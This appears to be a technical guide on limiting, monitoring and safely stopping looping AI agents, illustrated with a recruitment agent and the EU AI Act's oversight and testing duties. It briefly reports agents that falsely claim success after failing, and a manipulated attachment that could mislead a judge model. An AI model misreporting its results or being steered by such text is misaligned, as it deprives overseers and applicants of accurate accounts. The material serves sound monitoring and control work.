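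But a limit cuts off some groups' runs more often than others'. People with unusual careers or foreign qualifications tend to need more searches and more documents. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 applicants have foreign qualifications, and they account for 600 of the 1,000 legitimate runs that need more than 40 steps. A 40-step limit would then cut off 12% of their runs, compared with 0.4% of everyone else's. Even if a recruiter finishes every application that is cut off, those applicants may wait longer. The firm should therefore compare cut-off rates between groups before it chooses a limit. A large gap could justify 80 steps despite the higher cost.

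The limit also affects accuracy. If the firm measures accuracy only on completed runs, it leaves out many of the hardest applications, and the figure makes the service look better than it is for applicants. The share of applications that the limit cuts off should therefore appear next to the accuracy figure in the instructions for use.

The step limit can vary between applications. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes how the program, which assigns tasks to agents, computes each task's turn limit from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time available. The recruitment agent could get 30 steps plus five for each attachment. This would be fairer to applicants with many attachments, but it needs a maximum, since otherwise someone could attach 200 files and get 1,030 steps.

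### Runs that are supposed to be long

Some useful runs now last for days, and developers of such agents reasonably object that fixed caps defeat the agents' purpose. A limit that is too low also encourages people to work around it. Cloudflare's Workflows service, which runs long multi-step programs, used to stop each program at 1,024 steps. *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (Cloudflare, 2026) announced that the default for paying customers had risen to 10,000, so that they no longer had to split long jobs into child workflows. Splitting a job this way weakens the protection if each child has its own limit.

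The recruitment agent doesn't have this problem, because each application is a short task, even if there are many. The conflict is worse for coding and research agents, most of which fall outside Article 15. A single high cap gives them poor protection. If a legitimate run may need 5,000 steps, the cap has to allow that many, so an agent that gets stuck at step 50 can waste the other 4,950.

The developer can instead release the budget in batches of 200 steps. After each batch, the program saves its state and checks whether the work has advanced. If it has, the agent gets another batch, up to 25 in all. An agent that gets stuck at step 50 then wastes only 150 steps, provided that the check detects the problem. If the check misses it, the agent still stops at the overall limit of 5,000 steps.

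LangGraph supports this kind of renewal. If the program saves a checkpoint after every superstep, the developer can resume a run that has reached the limit and allow it more steps. The reply to nirgi includes code that does this as soon as the error occurs, raising the limit from 50 to 200 without checking whether the agent has made progress. Used once, this code only raises the limit, but in a loop it would work like Jenkins's wallet, giving the agent more steps whenever it ran out.

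The decision to renew therefore has to depend on something other than the budget having run out. The agent's own report of progress is weak evidence, because it comes from the same model that may be stuck. Requiring a person's approval is safer, but people can start approving out of habit. Jenkins exchanged messages with the agent throughout his expensive sessions, and described responding "Yeah, yeah, I like it, more of that" until the work had gone somewhere he did not want. A reviewer can judge better from results that ordinary code has counted, such as how many more tests pass or records are complete than at the last checkpoint.

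## Detecting repetition and lack of progress

A hard limit stops a stuck run only after the run has used up its allowance, while a loop detector can intervene much sooner.

A detector also makes it cheaper to allow long runs. In the earlier cost example, 500 stuck runs cost $5,220 a year under the 80-step limit. If a detector stopped 475 of them at step 20, those runs would cost $385 and the 25 it missed would cost $261, for a total of about $650.

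### What the halting problem rules out

Ideally, a provider would know before a run whether it will stop. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide this for every program and input. Suppose a program H always predicted correctly whether another program stops. A program D could then run H on D's own code and do the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D loops forever, and if H predicts that D will loop, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

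The theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all programs. Many programs can be proven to stop, such as one that counts to 60 and exits. A provider can therefore cap the number of steps any agent takes, and add a time limit in case a single step hangs, so that the run ends regardless of what the model outputs.

A step counter doesn't measure whether a run is useful. A run that would have ended by itself at step 59 may have made no progress since step 4. It is also rarely possible to prove that a run would continue forever. A simple program with no outside input must repeat itself once it returns to exactly the same state. That guarantee rarely applies to an agent, because its history grows with every step, its model's output can vary, and a failed database may recover. An alarm is therefore only evidence of a loop, and a detector can miss loops and flag healthy runs.

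### A stuck run

In the invented run below, the agent needs six facts about an applicant and cannot find out whether the employer recognises her degree. The detectors record alarms but do not stop the run.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the application and diploma | Five of the six facts |
| 2–4 | Search the database for "Norvale University", three times | No match each time |
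| 5 | Search for "University of Norvale" | No match |
| 6 | Reopen the diploma | The same text |
| 7 | Search for "University of Norvale" | No match |
| 8 | Reopen the diploma | The same text |
| 9 | Search for "Norvale University engineering degree" | No match |
| 10 | Search for "Norvale Polytechnic engineering diploma" | No match |
| 11 | Search the web for engineering schools founded in the 1960s | A list without Norvale |
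| 12 | Search the web for how employers assess foreign degrees | A general article |

### Matching identical calls

The simplest detector compares fingerprints of recent steps. It uses a hash, a short code computed from a text, which is the same for identical texts and almost always different for others. After each step, the program does the following:

1. It puts the tool call into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of arguments don't matter.
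2. It computes a hash of the call and its result together.
3. It raises an alarm if the last three hashes are identical.

This rule raises an alarm at step 4. It misses everything afterwards, because the agent alternates between two actions and then changes its wording.

A loop detector that compares the results of tool calls, as well as the calls themselves, avoids flagging many healthy runs. For example, an agent that repeatedly calls a "next page" function gets a different page each time, even though the call is the same. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that hashes only the tool's name and arguments, over the 20 most recent calls, and so could mistake paging for a loop.

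*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-8B, on puzzles that require many tool calls. With the full history available, 8.9% of the model's actions repeated an earlier call and got a new result, while 6.6% repeated an earlier call and got the same result. A detector that ignored results would therefore have flagged more repeats that brought new information than repeats that did not.

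Polling can still cause false alarms. If a background check takes hours, the agent may get the same "not ready" message many times, and the detector will flag a run that is only waiting. The detector will also miss a real loop if every error message contains a new timestamp or request number, because no two hashes will match. The program should remove such details before hashing and give polling tools their own rule.

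A single repeated call is too little evidence to stop a run. Chen and colleagues counted any repeated call with an identical result as a loop, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved about 52% of the tasks in which it looped, compared with 88% of the others. According to the same paper, the coding-agent platform OpenHands waits for four identical calls and results in a row.

The detector also needs its own record of the run. Many agents summarise old steps to save space, and in the DeLoop experiments this raised the share of Qwen3-8B's tasks that contained a loop from 29.0% to 57.3%. A detector that reads only the summary could miss these loops.

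### Finding longer cycles

To catch alternating actions, the program can compare sequences of hashes. After each step, it checks whether the last two hashes match the two before them, then repeats the check for sequences of three to ten. At step 8, the hashes for steps 7 and 8 match those for steps 5 and 6, so the program raises an alarm.

Counting how often each hash appears among the last 20 calls would also catch this alternation if it continued for one more step. But counting would also flag an agent that reopened the diploma three times while doing useful work in between. Sequence matching avoids that mistake because the calls in between have to repeat as well.

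*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents, instead looks for cycles in the state of the agent's surroundings. A cycle starts and ends in the same state, and it counts as a loop only if the same cycle follows immediately. This suits a game in which the agent moves back and forth. It would probably miss steps 5 to 8, because searching a database doesn't change it. Each search would count as a complete cycle, but a different cycle would follow, so none would count as a loop.

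Alternation seems to be rarer than plain repetition. In the DeLoop experiments, Qwen3-8B switched from one set of arguments to another and back in only 3.3% of tasks, but the odds of failure in those tasks were about three times as high.

Sequence matching fails as soon as the agent changes its wording at step 9. It can also flag a healthy routine, such as "open attachment, extract text, save", if the program compares the names of the actions but not their content.

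### Comparing meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For two vectors **u** and **v**, the program calculates

cosine similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The program compares each new action with the last few and raises an alarm when several of the similarities exceed a threshold, such as 0.85. If the searches at steps 9 and 10 have a similarity of 0.91 with each other and with the earlier searches, the detector flags them despite the new wording.

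A version that needs less computation counts shared words. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* flags an agent's reasoning as stagnant when over 75% of the distinct words in two consecutive passages appear in both. The searches at steps 9 and 10 share only "Norvale" and "engineering" out of six distinct words, or 33%, so this method would miss them.

Neither version catches steps 11 and 12, because the searches are about different things. Both versions can also confuse different questions that look alike. For example, searches for two universities of applied sciences in different cities may score above 0.85, even if both searches are necessary.

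Near-duplicate calls are common in healthy runs. In the DeLoop experiments, 76% of Qwen3-8B's tasks contained them, and the odds of failure were about a third lower in those tasks than in the rest. Similar searches may often mean that an agent is refining its approach.

### Measuring progress

Instead of looking for repetition, the program can check whether the work is advancing. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system of cooperating search agents, tracks how much of the required information the agents have found and how many pieces of evidence they have collected. If *C* is the first quantity and *E* the second, a run has stalled at step *t* when neither has grown over the last *w* steps:

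*C*(*t*) = *C*(*t* − *w*) and *E*(*t*) = *E*(*t* − *w*)

In the example, *C* stays at five facts after step 1. With *w* = 8, the detector raises an alarm at step 9, however varied the searches are. The program should count only evidence that bears on a missing fact. If it counted every new document as evidence, the useless list at step 11 would increase *E* and end the alarm.

A coding agent needs a different measure. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes a detector that looks for repeated reading without an edit and for repeated failing commands. The detector uses fixed rules and needs no model call. In one recorded run, it fired when the agent repeated a call after seven turns without changing any source code.

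Progress measures wrongly flag work that produces results late. The recruitment agent may spend ten steps reading a long portfolio before it can record a fact, so the program should also count pages read for the first time as progress. It should treat paging through search results similarly. Open-ended tasks may have no good quantity to count.

Stalls can be common without accounting for many of an agent's total steps. In tests of *DynSTEER* (2026), a system that reviews agents while they run, progress stalled in 12.8% of tasks on a coding benchmark and 24.6% on a tool-use benchmark. Stopping the agent at those stalls saved less than 5% of all steps on either benchmark.

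### Asking a second model

A second model can judge whether the recent steps helped. The program gives it the task, the last ten or so actions and results, and written criteria. For example, *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes "real loops", where the repeated steps are identical and add nothing, from "benign repetitions", where a variation brings further progress. At step 12, a capable judge could flag that the last two searches had little to do with the missing fact.

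The judge needs the agent's history, because in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) a cheap model that looked for problems in a single screenshot did no better than chance. The judge also reads untrusted text, so a manipulated attachment could make it report that more checks are necessary. To save model calls, it makes sense to use the judge only after a cheaper method has raised an alarm.

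An agent's own final report is a poor guide to whether it made progress. Of the 71 failed runs that Kumar and colleagues examined, 64 ended with the agent claiming success. In one of those 64, the agent had written "I've been going in circles" in its reasoning.

Asking the model during the run whether it can still finish seems to work better. In *BAGEN* (2026), models estimated this at each turn, and the program stopped the run if the answer was no. This saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For the recruitment agent, even 1.6 points would amount to 1,600 applications a year.

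### How well detectors work on real runs

The evidence is thin, because few studies test loop detectors on whole runs that people have labelled. George, Ray and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*. They built a stock-market agent, collected 1,575 runs and found "bad cycles" in 57 of them, where the agent hit the framework's recursion limit or kept regenerating information it already had.

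| Method | Bad cycles found | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent links between components | 44% | 5% |
| Repeated sequences | 88% | 30% |
| Similar content, using embeddings | 91% | 16% |
| Repeated sequences, confirmed by similar content | 86% | 62% |

The embedding method alone raised 267 false alarms, mainly because tables of share prices for different companies had similar embeddings. Requiring both signs of a loop reduced false alarms to about 30, or 2% of the healthy runs, and missed only a few more loops.

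These figures are probably optimistic, because George and colleagues chose the best thresholds using the same runs for which they report results. With only 57 bad cycles, the measured 86% is compatible with a true rate of about 75% to 93%. They also analysed finished runs, so the figures do not show how early an alarm would have come.

A small trained classifier did better on an easier task. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained it to recognise from an agent's last few steps whether the agent was stuck. It found 92% of the stuck passages, and 91% of its alarms were correct. However, a stronger model had supplied the labels, and the researchers had discarded cases on which that model's repeated judgements disagreed, so the test lacked the hardest cases.

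Other monitors predict failure in general, and loops are only one cause of failure. The monitor by Kumar and colleagues scores how unusual each step is compared with successful runs, using signs such as token use and phrases like "not working". It adds up the scores:

*W*(*t*) = max(0, *W*(*t* − 1) + *S*(*t*) − 0.5)

Here *S* is the score of the current step and *W* is the running total. If every step scores 1.5, the total rises by 1 each time and reaches the alarm threshold of 16.97 after 17 steps. One odd step has little effect, and ordinary steps bring the total back down.

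This monitor detected 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and flagged 6.6% of successful runs. In a separate comparison at similar false-alarm rates, it detected 41% of failures, while a simple alarm based on the number of steps detected 34%. Much of a complicated detector's performance may therefore come from detecting that a run is long. Before relying on a detector, a provider should check that it clearly outperforms a step count.

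Lewis's detector has no accuracy figure of its own. A coding agent solved 72 of 169 tasks with the package that includes the detector, up from 43 without it, but the package also shortened old tool results, which may explain much of the gain.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 0.5% of the recruitment agent's 100,000 runs loop, and a detector catches 95% of loops and wrongly flags 2% of other runs. It finds 475 of the 500 loops and raises 1,990 false alarms among the other 99,500 runs. Only 19% of the 2,465 alarms are real.

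A loop detector that seems accurate can still raise mostly false alarms, because healthy runs are so much more common than loops that even a small share of them can outnumber the loops. George and colleagues report that 62% of alarms were real, in a set of runs where 3.6% were loops. A provider can't assume the same figure for its own system, because it depends on how common loops are. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but only 0.5% loops, about 18% of alarms would be real.

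Most of a monitor's alarms can be correct even when it does little better than chance. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that 86% of one coding-agent monitor's alarms were correct at a setting that caught 85% of failures. It also reports a "lift" of 1.02, which normally means that the alarms were correct only 1.02 times as often as alarms on randomly chosen runs would be. Most of the runs had probably failed, so even random alarms would usually have been correct.

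A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more loops. The last two rows below are invented settings for the same detector.

| Loops caught | Healthy runs flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 475 | 1,990 | 19% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 400 | 199 | 67% |
| 60% | 0.05% | 300 | 50 | 86% |

The second setting looks better for the recruitment agent because the hard limit still stops the 100 loops that the detector misses. Without a hard limit, those loops could run indefinitely, and the firm would have to accept many more false alarms to catch them.

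The right threshold also depends on what an alarm costs. If every alarm ends the run and a recruiter then spends ten minutes on the application, 1,990 false alarms take 332 hours, or about $13,300 at $40 an hour. Catching 475 loops saves at most about $2,900 in input tokens under a 60-step limit. On these figures, the detector saves more than it costs only if it flags fewer than about 0.43% of healthy runs. The firm might accept a higher rate if that spared applicants a harmful delay, or if alarms triggered a cheaper response than ending the run.

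*RESCUE* (2026) reports the same problem in robots. A monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress caught 88% of failures, but it also flagged 7.25% of successful runs. Its threshold was meant to keep that rate at 5%, and the monitor would be worth using only if the rate were at most 1.01%.

Some methods instead set the share of successful runs that must survive. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) does this with a detector that reads the model's internal activity, which a firm renting a commercial model usually cannot access. With a target of 90%, it cut generated tokens by up to 60%. Losing the other 10% of successful runs may be acceptable for cheap tasks that the agent can retry, but at the recruitment agent's scale it could mean stopping almost 10,000 healthy runs a year.

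False alarms may also affect some groups of applicants more than others. If half of the 1,990 false alarms involved the 5,000 applicants with foreign qualifications, whose runs often need more searches, the detector would wrongly flag about 20% of that group and about 1% of everyone else. The firm should compare false-alarm rates between groups, as it does for the step limit.

Reviewers would see about seven alarms a day, of which one or two would be real. They may start dismissing alarms out of habit, or add exceptions to reduce their number. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that such exceptions accumulate in the rules that security teams use to detect attacks. One maintainer added a broad exception with a note telling users to narrow it, and the exception stayed unchanged for three and a half years. In the recruitment agent, an exception for repeated database queries would silence many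 false alarms but also hide the loops that a database failure causes. Each exception should therefore have an expiry date and cover one specific call.

A threshold can also stop working when the agent changes. When Kumar and colleagues replaced their task-planning model, their monitor's false-alarm rate tripled. If the same happened to the recruitment agent's detector, a false-alarm rate of 2% would rise to 6%, and only about 7% of alarms would be real. The firm should therefore recalibrate the detector on new successful runs whenever it changes the model.

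## Stopping an agent safely

When a detector raises an alarm or a run reaches its limit, the program has to deal with both the run and the work the agent has already done. Killing the process is the simplest response, but it can do harm. Killing the accounting agent halfway through correcting a ledger entry might have left the books worse than before. A recruitment run that stops after scoring an applicant but before replying can leave that person without an answer.

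### Five responses, from mild to severe

Because many alarms are false, the program should usually start with a response that does little damage to a healthy run, and escalate if the problem continues.

| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the agent to try another approach | First alarm, with no harm under way | "The database has no entry for this university. Record the degree as unresolved." |
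| Block the repeated action | One call is failing or doing harm, and the agent can finish without it | The program refuses a third request to the verification service |
| Return to a checkpoint | The agent took a wrong turn, and the program can restore whatever it changed | The run resumes from before the agent misread a diploma |
| Hand over to a person | The agent lacks information or authority, or nobody knows whether an action took effect | A recruiter decides whether to recognise the degree |
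| End the run | The run has reached a hard limit, an attack seems likely, or damage is continuing | The agent is emailing applicants repeatedly |

A prompt works best if it gives the model a fact it lacked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 34 runs, the system responded to the error, usually with a new plan or a retry, but no response fully removed it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken assumption behind the loop, so the loop came back in a different form.

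This is a good reason to prompt the agent once and then use something stronger. It doesn't show that new plans never work, because the sample contained only failed runs and the analysis followed errors that had lasted until the failure, which largely excluded successful repairs.

Once an agent reaches the limit set by LangChain's limiter for tool calls, further calls to the tool return an error message by default. Other tools keep working, and the run continues until the model ends it. The agent can start looping with another tool, so the run still needs a hard limit. Developers can instead set the limiter to raise an error or end the run. LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware*, which counts model calls, ends the run by default. A developer who uses both limiters should set the response for each one explicitly.

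If a run resumes from a checkpoint with only its old history, the model may repeat its mistake. The tool in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore returns the agent to an earlier state together with a lesson about what went wrong. But many faults predate any useful checkpoint. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so restoring the state would have brought it back. The program should also keep the usage counter outside the checkpoint, because otherwise each return would give the agent a new budget.

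In the invented run about Norvale University, the program could prompt the agent at step 4 and block its searches at step 8 if they continued. At step 9, when the agent still had only five of the six facts, the program could hand the case over to a recruiter. A checkpoint would not help, because the agent's sources don't show whether the employer recognises the degree.

The program should skip the milder responses when harm is already under way. For example, if the agent is repeatedly sending someone's personal data to an outside service, the program should block the call immediately.

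### Containing half-finished work

Returning an agent to an earlier state does not return the world to it. As *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, removing steps from the prompt undoes neither a file change nor a request that has already gone out. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes by how far someone can undo them. Applied to the recruitment agent, they look like this:

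| Class | Example | What to do after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading an application | Nothing |
| Reversible | Writing a provisional score | Withdraw the score |
| Compensable | Sending the wrong reply | Send a correction |
| Irreversible | Giving an applicant's details to an outside service | Record the disclosure and tell the person responsible |

An action's class depends on its consequences. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow. But an applicant rejected by mistake may accept another job before the correction arrives, so a cautious provider would treat rejections as irreversible.

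A call that times out is harder to classify, because the action may or may not have happened. Suppose the agent tries to email a reply to an applicant and gets no confirmation. The mail server may never have received the request, or it may still be processing it and will send the email after 90 seconds. If the agent checks the sent folder after 30 seconds, it finds nothing in either case. Sending the email again could give the applicant a duplicate, while doing nothing could leave them without a reply.

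Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem without a known maximum delay. In Li's tests, leading models duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases when it had already happened and only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% of cases when the original request was still being processed.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the program attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key only once and returns the original result if the key arrives again. In Li's tests, offering keys for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4% of cases, and the remaining duplicates came from agents that had omitted or changed the key. According to *RetryBench* (2026), none of the 432 delayed requests that Li's agents repeated with the original key caused a duplicate. Ordinary code should therefore create the key, for example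 from the application number, because a model may word a repeated request differently.

Keys prevent duplicates only if the receiving service supports them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 12 workflows in which confirmations went missing. Simple retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Attaching keys reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the services recognised them.

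Developers can use the saga pattern from database research for actions that the program can reverse or offset. Each action gets a compensating action, and after a failure the program runs these in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that does this for agents. If a failure occurs after the recruitment agent has scored and then shortlisted an applicant, the program first removes the shortlist entry and then withdraws the score. A compensating action can also fail, so it needs its own limit on attempts, or the clean-up could become another loop.

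Developers should not assume that their framework can undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state and found only 27 that offered any form of rollback. Even fewer offered a way to undo effects on outside systems, such as payments.

Delaying an irreversible action is often easier than repairing its effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) identifies the moment a tool call leaves the system as the last point at which it can be blocked without having to compensate for its effects. The recruitment agent could put each reply in an outbox, and separate code would send it only if the run has ended normally, the score is final, and no earlier attempt to reply exists. If the run stops early, the draft stays in the outbox. This delay is acceptable for most replies, but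 it would be unacceptable for an agent that dispatches ambulances.

### Stopping everything the agent started

A parent agent can stop while its sub-agents, queued jobs and rented servers continue. The program can ask them to stop too, but the request may not work. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's server may ignore a cancellation if it has already finished the work or cannot cancel it. The Agent Client Protocol also lets the receiver finish a request despite a cancellation. The program therefore has to control what can start as well as ask running work to stop. A workable order is:

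1. **Refuse new work.** The service that holds the access keys rejects any new call with the run's number, including calls from sub-agents.
2. **Cancel running work.** The program sends cancellations to every sub-agent and open tool call.
3. **Clear waiting work.** It removes queued jobs, scheduled tasks and automatic restarts, and shuts down servers that the run started.
4. **Wait for a fixed time.** It records each remaining call as completed, cancelled or unknown.
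5. **Secure the result.** It moves the task to its safe state and notifies whoever is responsible.

The program should refuse new work before it cancels sub-agents. Otherwise, the parent could start replacements faster than the program cancels them. The calls marked "unknown" also need attention later. Under the Model Context Protocol, software that cancels a request should ignore any late response. That is sensible for the agent, but the program should still save the response because it may be the only evidence that an email was sent.

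### Safe states and watchdog timers

In safety engineering, a safe state is a condition that a machine can stay in without unacceptable danger. On many trains, air pressure keeps the brakes released, so a burst hose stops the train. A watchdog timer protects against software that hangs, using a counter, often in separate hardware, that the main program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program misses a reset, the timer restarts the device or puts it into a safe state. Some watchdogs also react to resets that come too early, which can be a sign that the program is skipping work.

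An agent can have a similar supervisor outside its own cycle, but an ordinary watchdog would miss most execution loops because a looping agent completes every step on time and would keep resetting the timer. The reset should therefore require progress, such as a newly established fact, and the run should also have a fixed maximum length. Under the Model Context Protocol, software may likewise restart the timeout clock when a server reports progress, but it should always enforce a maximum.

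Restarting helps an agent less than it helps a simple controller. A controller returns to a known state and reads its sensors again. A restarted recruitment agent would read the same application and query the same database, so it could easily get stuck in the same place. Restarting also would not undo any email sent during the first attempt.

Agents also lack a general safe state, as do some machines. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. When a recruitment agent is stopped, its applicants still need a decision before the vacancy closes, so its safe state has to include a person who takes over in time.

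### What the law requires of a stop

Article 14, on human oversight, is more specific about safe stops than Article 15(4), which only mentions fail-safe plans. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it, for instance with a stop button, and bring it to "a halt in a safe state". This requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

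Article 14 does not define a safe state, so the provider has to define one for each stage of the task. A button that only killed the recruitment agent's process would probably not be enough, because it could leave an unfinished score in the ranking. The employer's recruiters also need to be able to stop one run, every run for a vacancy, or the whole agent. If they could only stop everything, they might hesitate to press the button over a single application.

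Articles 14 and 15 require different things. An automatic step limit cannot replace a stop button, because it does not let a person intervene, and the button works only if someone is watching. Both can trigger the same stopping procedure, so the provider has to build and test it only once. Article 14 also requires that people be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, which is another reason to hold replies in an outbox, where a recruiter can still change them.

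### Whether a person can be the main protection

A trained supervisor with a stop button may be enough protection for a slow agent that asks before each important action, since a person understands the context better than a step counter does. This would not have worked for the accounting agent, which made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour. If checking a call takes ten seconds, keeping up would have required about 42 people working without a break. A single supervisor watching a cost display would have done better, but the charges would have kept mounting until that person reacted.

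People also miss errors when they have time to look for them. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident in their checks but missed defects that produced no visible error.

Under Article 14, human oversight supplements the Act's other requirements, including robustness under Article 15. Oversight is meant to reduce risks "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". A provider could therefore hardly justify leaving out automatic limits by pointing to the stop button.

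An automatic limit can end a run within seconds, but a recruiter has to judge what would be fair to the applicant, and can do so only for a manageable number of cases. Nannini and colleagues suggest dividing the work by having the infrastructure route every proposed action to a set level of oversight and record the human decision.

For the recruitment agent, reading and searching would need no approval. Approving all 274 replies a day, at a minute each, would take about 4.6 hours. The 60-step limit in the earlier example would stop about 800 runs a year (500 stuck and 300 legitimate), or roughly two a day. Reviewing those would take a recruiter about 22 minutes a day. The employer could start by having a person review the stopped runs and the rejections, where human judgement matters most.

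### A run that stops between the score and the reply

Suppose the recruitment agent writes a score of 62 out of 100, continues checking the applicant's degree, and reaches its step limit before it replies. The program could let the score stand, reject the applicant by default, or refer the application to a recruiter.

Letting the score stand is a form of failing open, in which the process continues as if nothing had gone wrong. This might be harmless if only the mail server had failed, but here the score may rest on five of the six necessary facts and still look finished in the ranking. Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case in a public collection of agent failures. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter crashed the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

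Rejecting the applicant is a form of failing closed, which means refusing when in doubt. This works well for electronic payments, because refusing a doubtful transfer usually leaves the money where it was. But a rejection changes the applicant's position and may deprive them of the job. It looks cautious only from the employer's side, because it keeps out unsuitable candidates, while the Act is meant to protect the applicant.

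A default rejection would also affect some groups much more than others. With the 40-step limit discussed earlier, the agent would reject 12% of applicants with foreign qualifications because their files needed too many steps, compared with 0.4% of everyone else. Rejecting applicants by default could also breach data protection law. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the GDPR among the rules for recruitment agents. That article generally gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a rejection triggered by a step counter would be hard to defend.

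Referral is the safest of the three. The program marks the score as provisional, keeps it out of the ranking and leaves the reply in the outbox. The reply thus fails closed, which is right because nobody can take back a sent email. The recruiter receives the application with the reason for the stop, the facts still missing, and a note on whether any message may already have gone out. The note should come from the mail server's records, not the agent, because the agent reported success in 90% of Li's test cases with a duplicated action. It also makes sense for the recruiter to read the application before seeing the score, to reduce the risk, named in Article 14, of relying too much on a system's output.

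Referral protects the applicant only if a recruiter acts on it before the employer completes its shortlist. Otherwise, the effect is the same as a default rejection. The program should therefore keep the shortlist open until a recruiter has dealt with every referred application for that vacancy.

A large failure can also overwhelm the recruiters. If the database went down for a day and the program referred all 274 applications to the recruiters, they would have about 46 hours of extra work. It would be better for the program to leave new applications unprocessed until the database recovers, and refer only those whose vacancies are about to close.

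## Testing whether the controls work

Before a provider can sell a high-risk agent, it has to test the agent and the controls that stop it. A sceptical assessor, such as a national authority or a large customer, will want to know how the provider ran these tests and how often the controls failed.

The testing duties are in Article 9, on risk management. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, testing has to help the provider find suitable risk measures and ensure that the system performs consistently for its purpose and meets the Act's high-risk requirements. The provider can test throughout development but must test before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

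The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so the provider has to choose them before it sees any results. A threshold of 80% is worthless as evidence if the software firm chose it after finding that its loop detector catches 83% of loops. A "probabilistic" threshold allows some failures, so it can be a rate, such as at most one escaped loop in 1,000.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends setting minimum results before the runs and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. Separate results matter under Article 9 too, because the remaining risk has to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. A detector could have a good average score and still miss most loops involving foreign diplomas.

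The evidence needed also depends on the claim being tested. A reviewer can check that "no run can exceed 60 steps" by following every path through the code, and a single counterexample refutes it. "The detector catches 95% of loops" is a claim about frequency, so it allows for some misses and can be true for one mix of loops but false for another.

### Showing that a hard limit holds

The firm should first review every path that can call the model or a tool to confirm that each one uses the same counter. A static scanner, such as the one by Hou and colleagues, can help find cycles that no limit covers. The firm should then run tests that force the situations in which limits tend to fail.

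A short script that always requests another step can replace the language model in most of these tests. A hard limit must hold whatever the model outputs, so the script is a harsher test than a real model, and it costs almost nothing to run.

| Situation | How to force it | Correct result with a 60-step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Endless tool requests | The script always requests another search | The run stops after step 60 |
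| Endless output without tools | Every score fails the format check | The run stops after step 60 |
| Concurrent sub-agents | Ten sub-agents pause just before drawing on a shared budget with one attempt left | One call goes out and the program refuses nine |
| Restart | The tester kills the program after step 59, and the job queue restarts it | The run gets one more step |
| Return to a checkpoint | The program restores the state from step 20 after step 50 | The run has 10 steps left, not 40 |
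| Call under way | Time runs out while a tool is still responding | No new call starts, and the program saves the late response |

A test of concurrent sub-agents has to bring their spending close to the limit. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 0.060 cents, with each call costing 0.023 cents. Without a lock on the counter, all three checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, and together they spent 0.069 cents in each of the 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation before each call, none of the 30 trials exceeded the budget. The faulty version also stayed within a budget of 0.100 cents because three calls fit, so a tester who used only a generous budget would have missed the fault.

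The tester should also count the calls that the program refuses, because a limit that blocks every call is never exceeded but makes the agent useless. The locked version let only one of the three sub-agents proceed, because it reserved 0.031 cents for each call and two reservations would have exceeded the 0.060-cent limit.

Calls under way need their own test, because a crash can leave it unclear whether they went through. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, reserves the most a call could use, as described earlier for a shared budget. If this can't be determined afterwards, the system charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement of what the call used. It also keeps unresolved reservations after a failure so that they can be used in recovery. To test this, the firm can kill the program after it sends a request but before the answer arrives. If the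 restarted program has no record of the call, an agent that keeps crashing could keep spending.

A firm can support a claim about step limits with its own code, but a claim about spending limits also depends on the model company. Khan's spending bound holds only if the program never underestimates a call's cost, prices stay the same during the session, and the model company reports usage correctly and respects the cap on output. Reasoning models break the last condition because model companies bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap does not cover. The firm should state these conditions next to any claim about a run's maximum cost.

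### Measuring the detector and the stop

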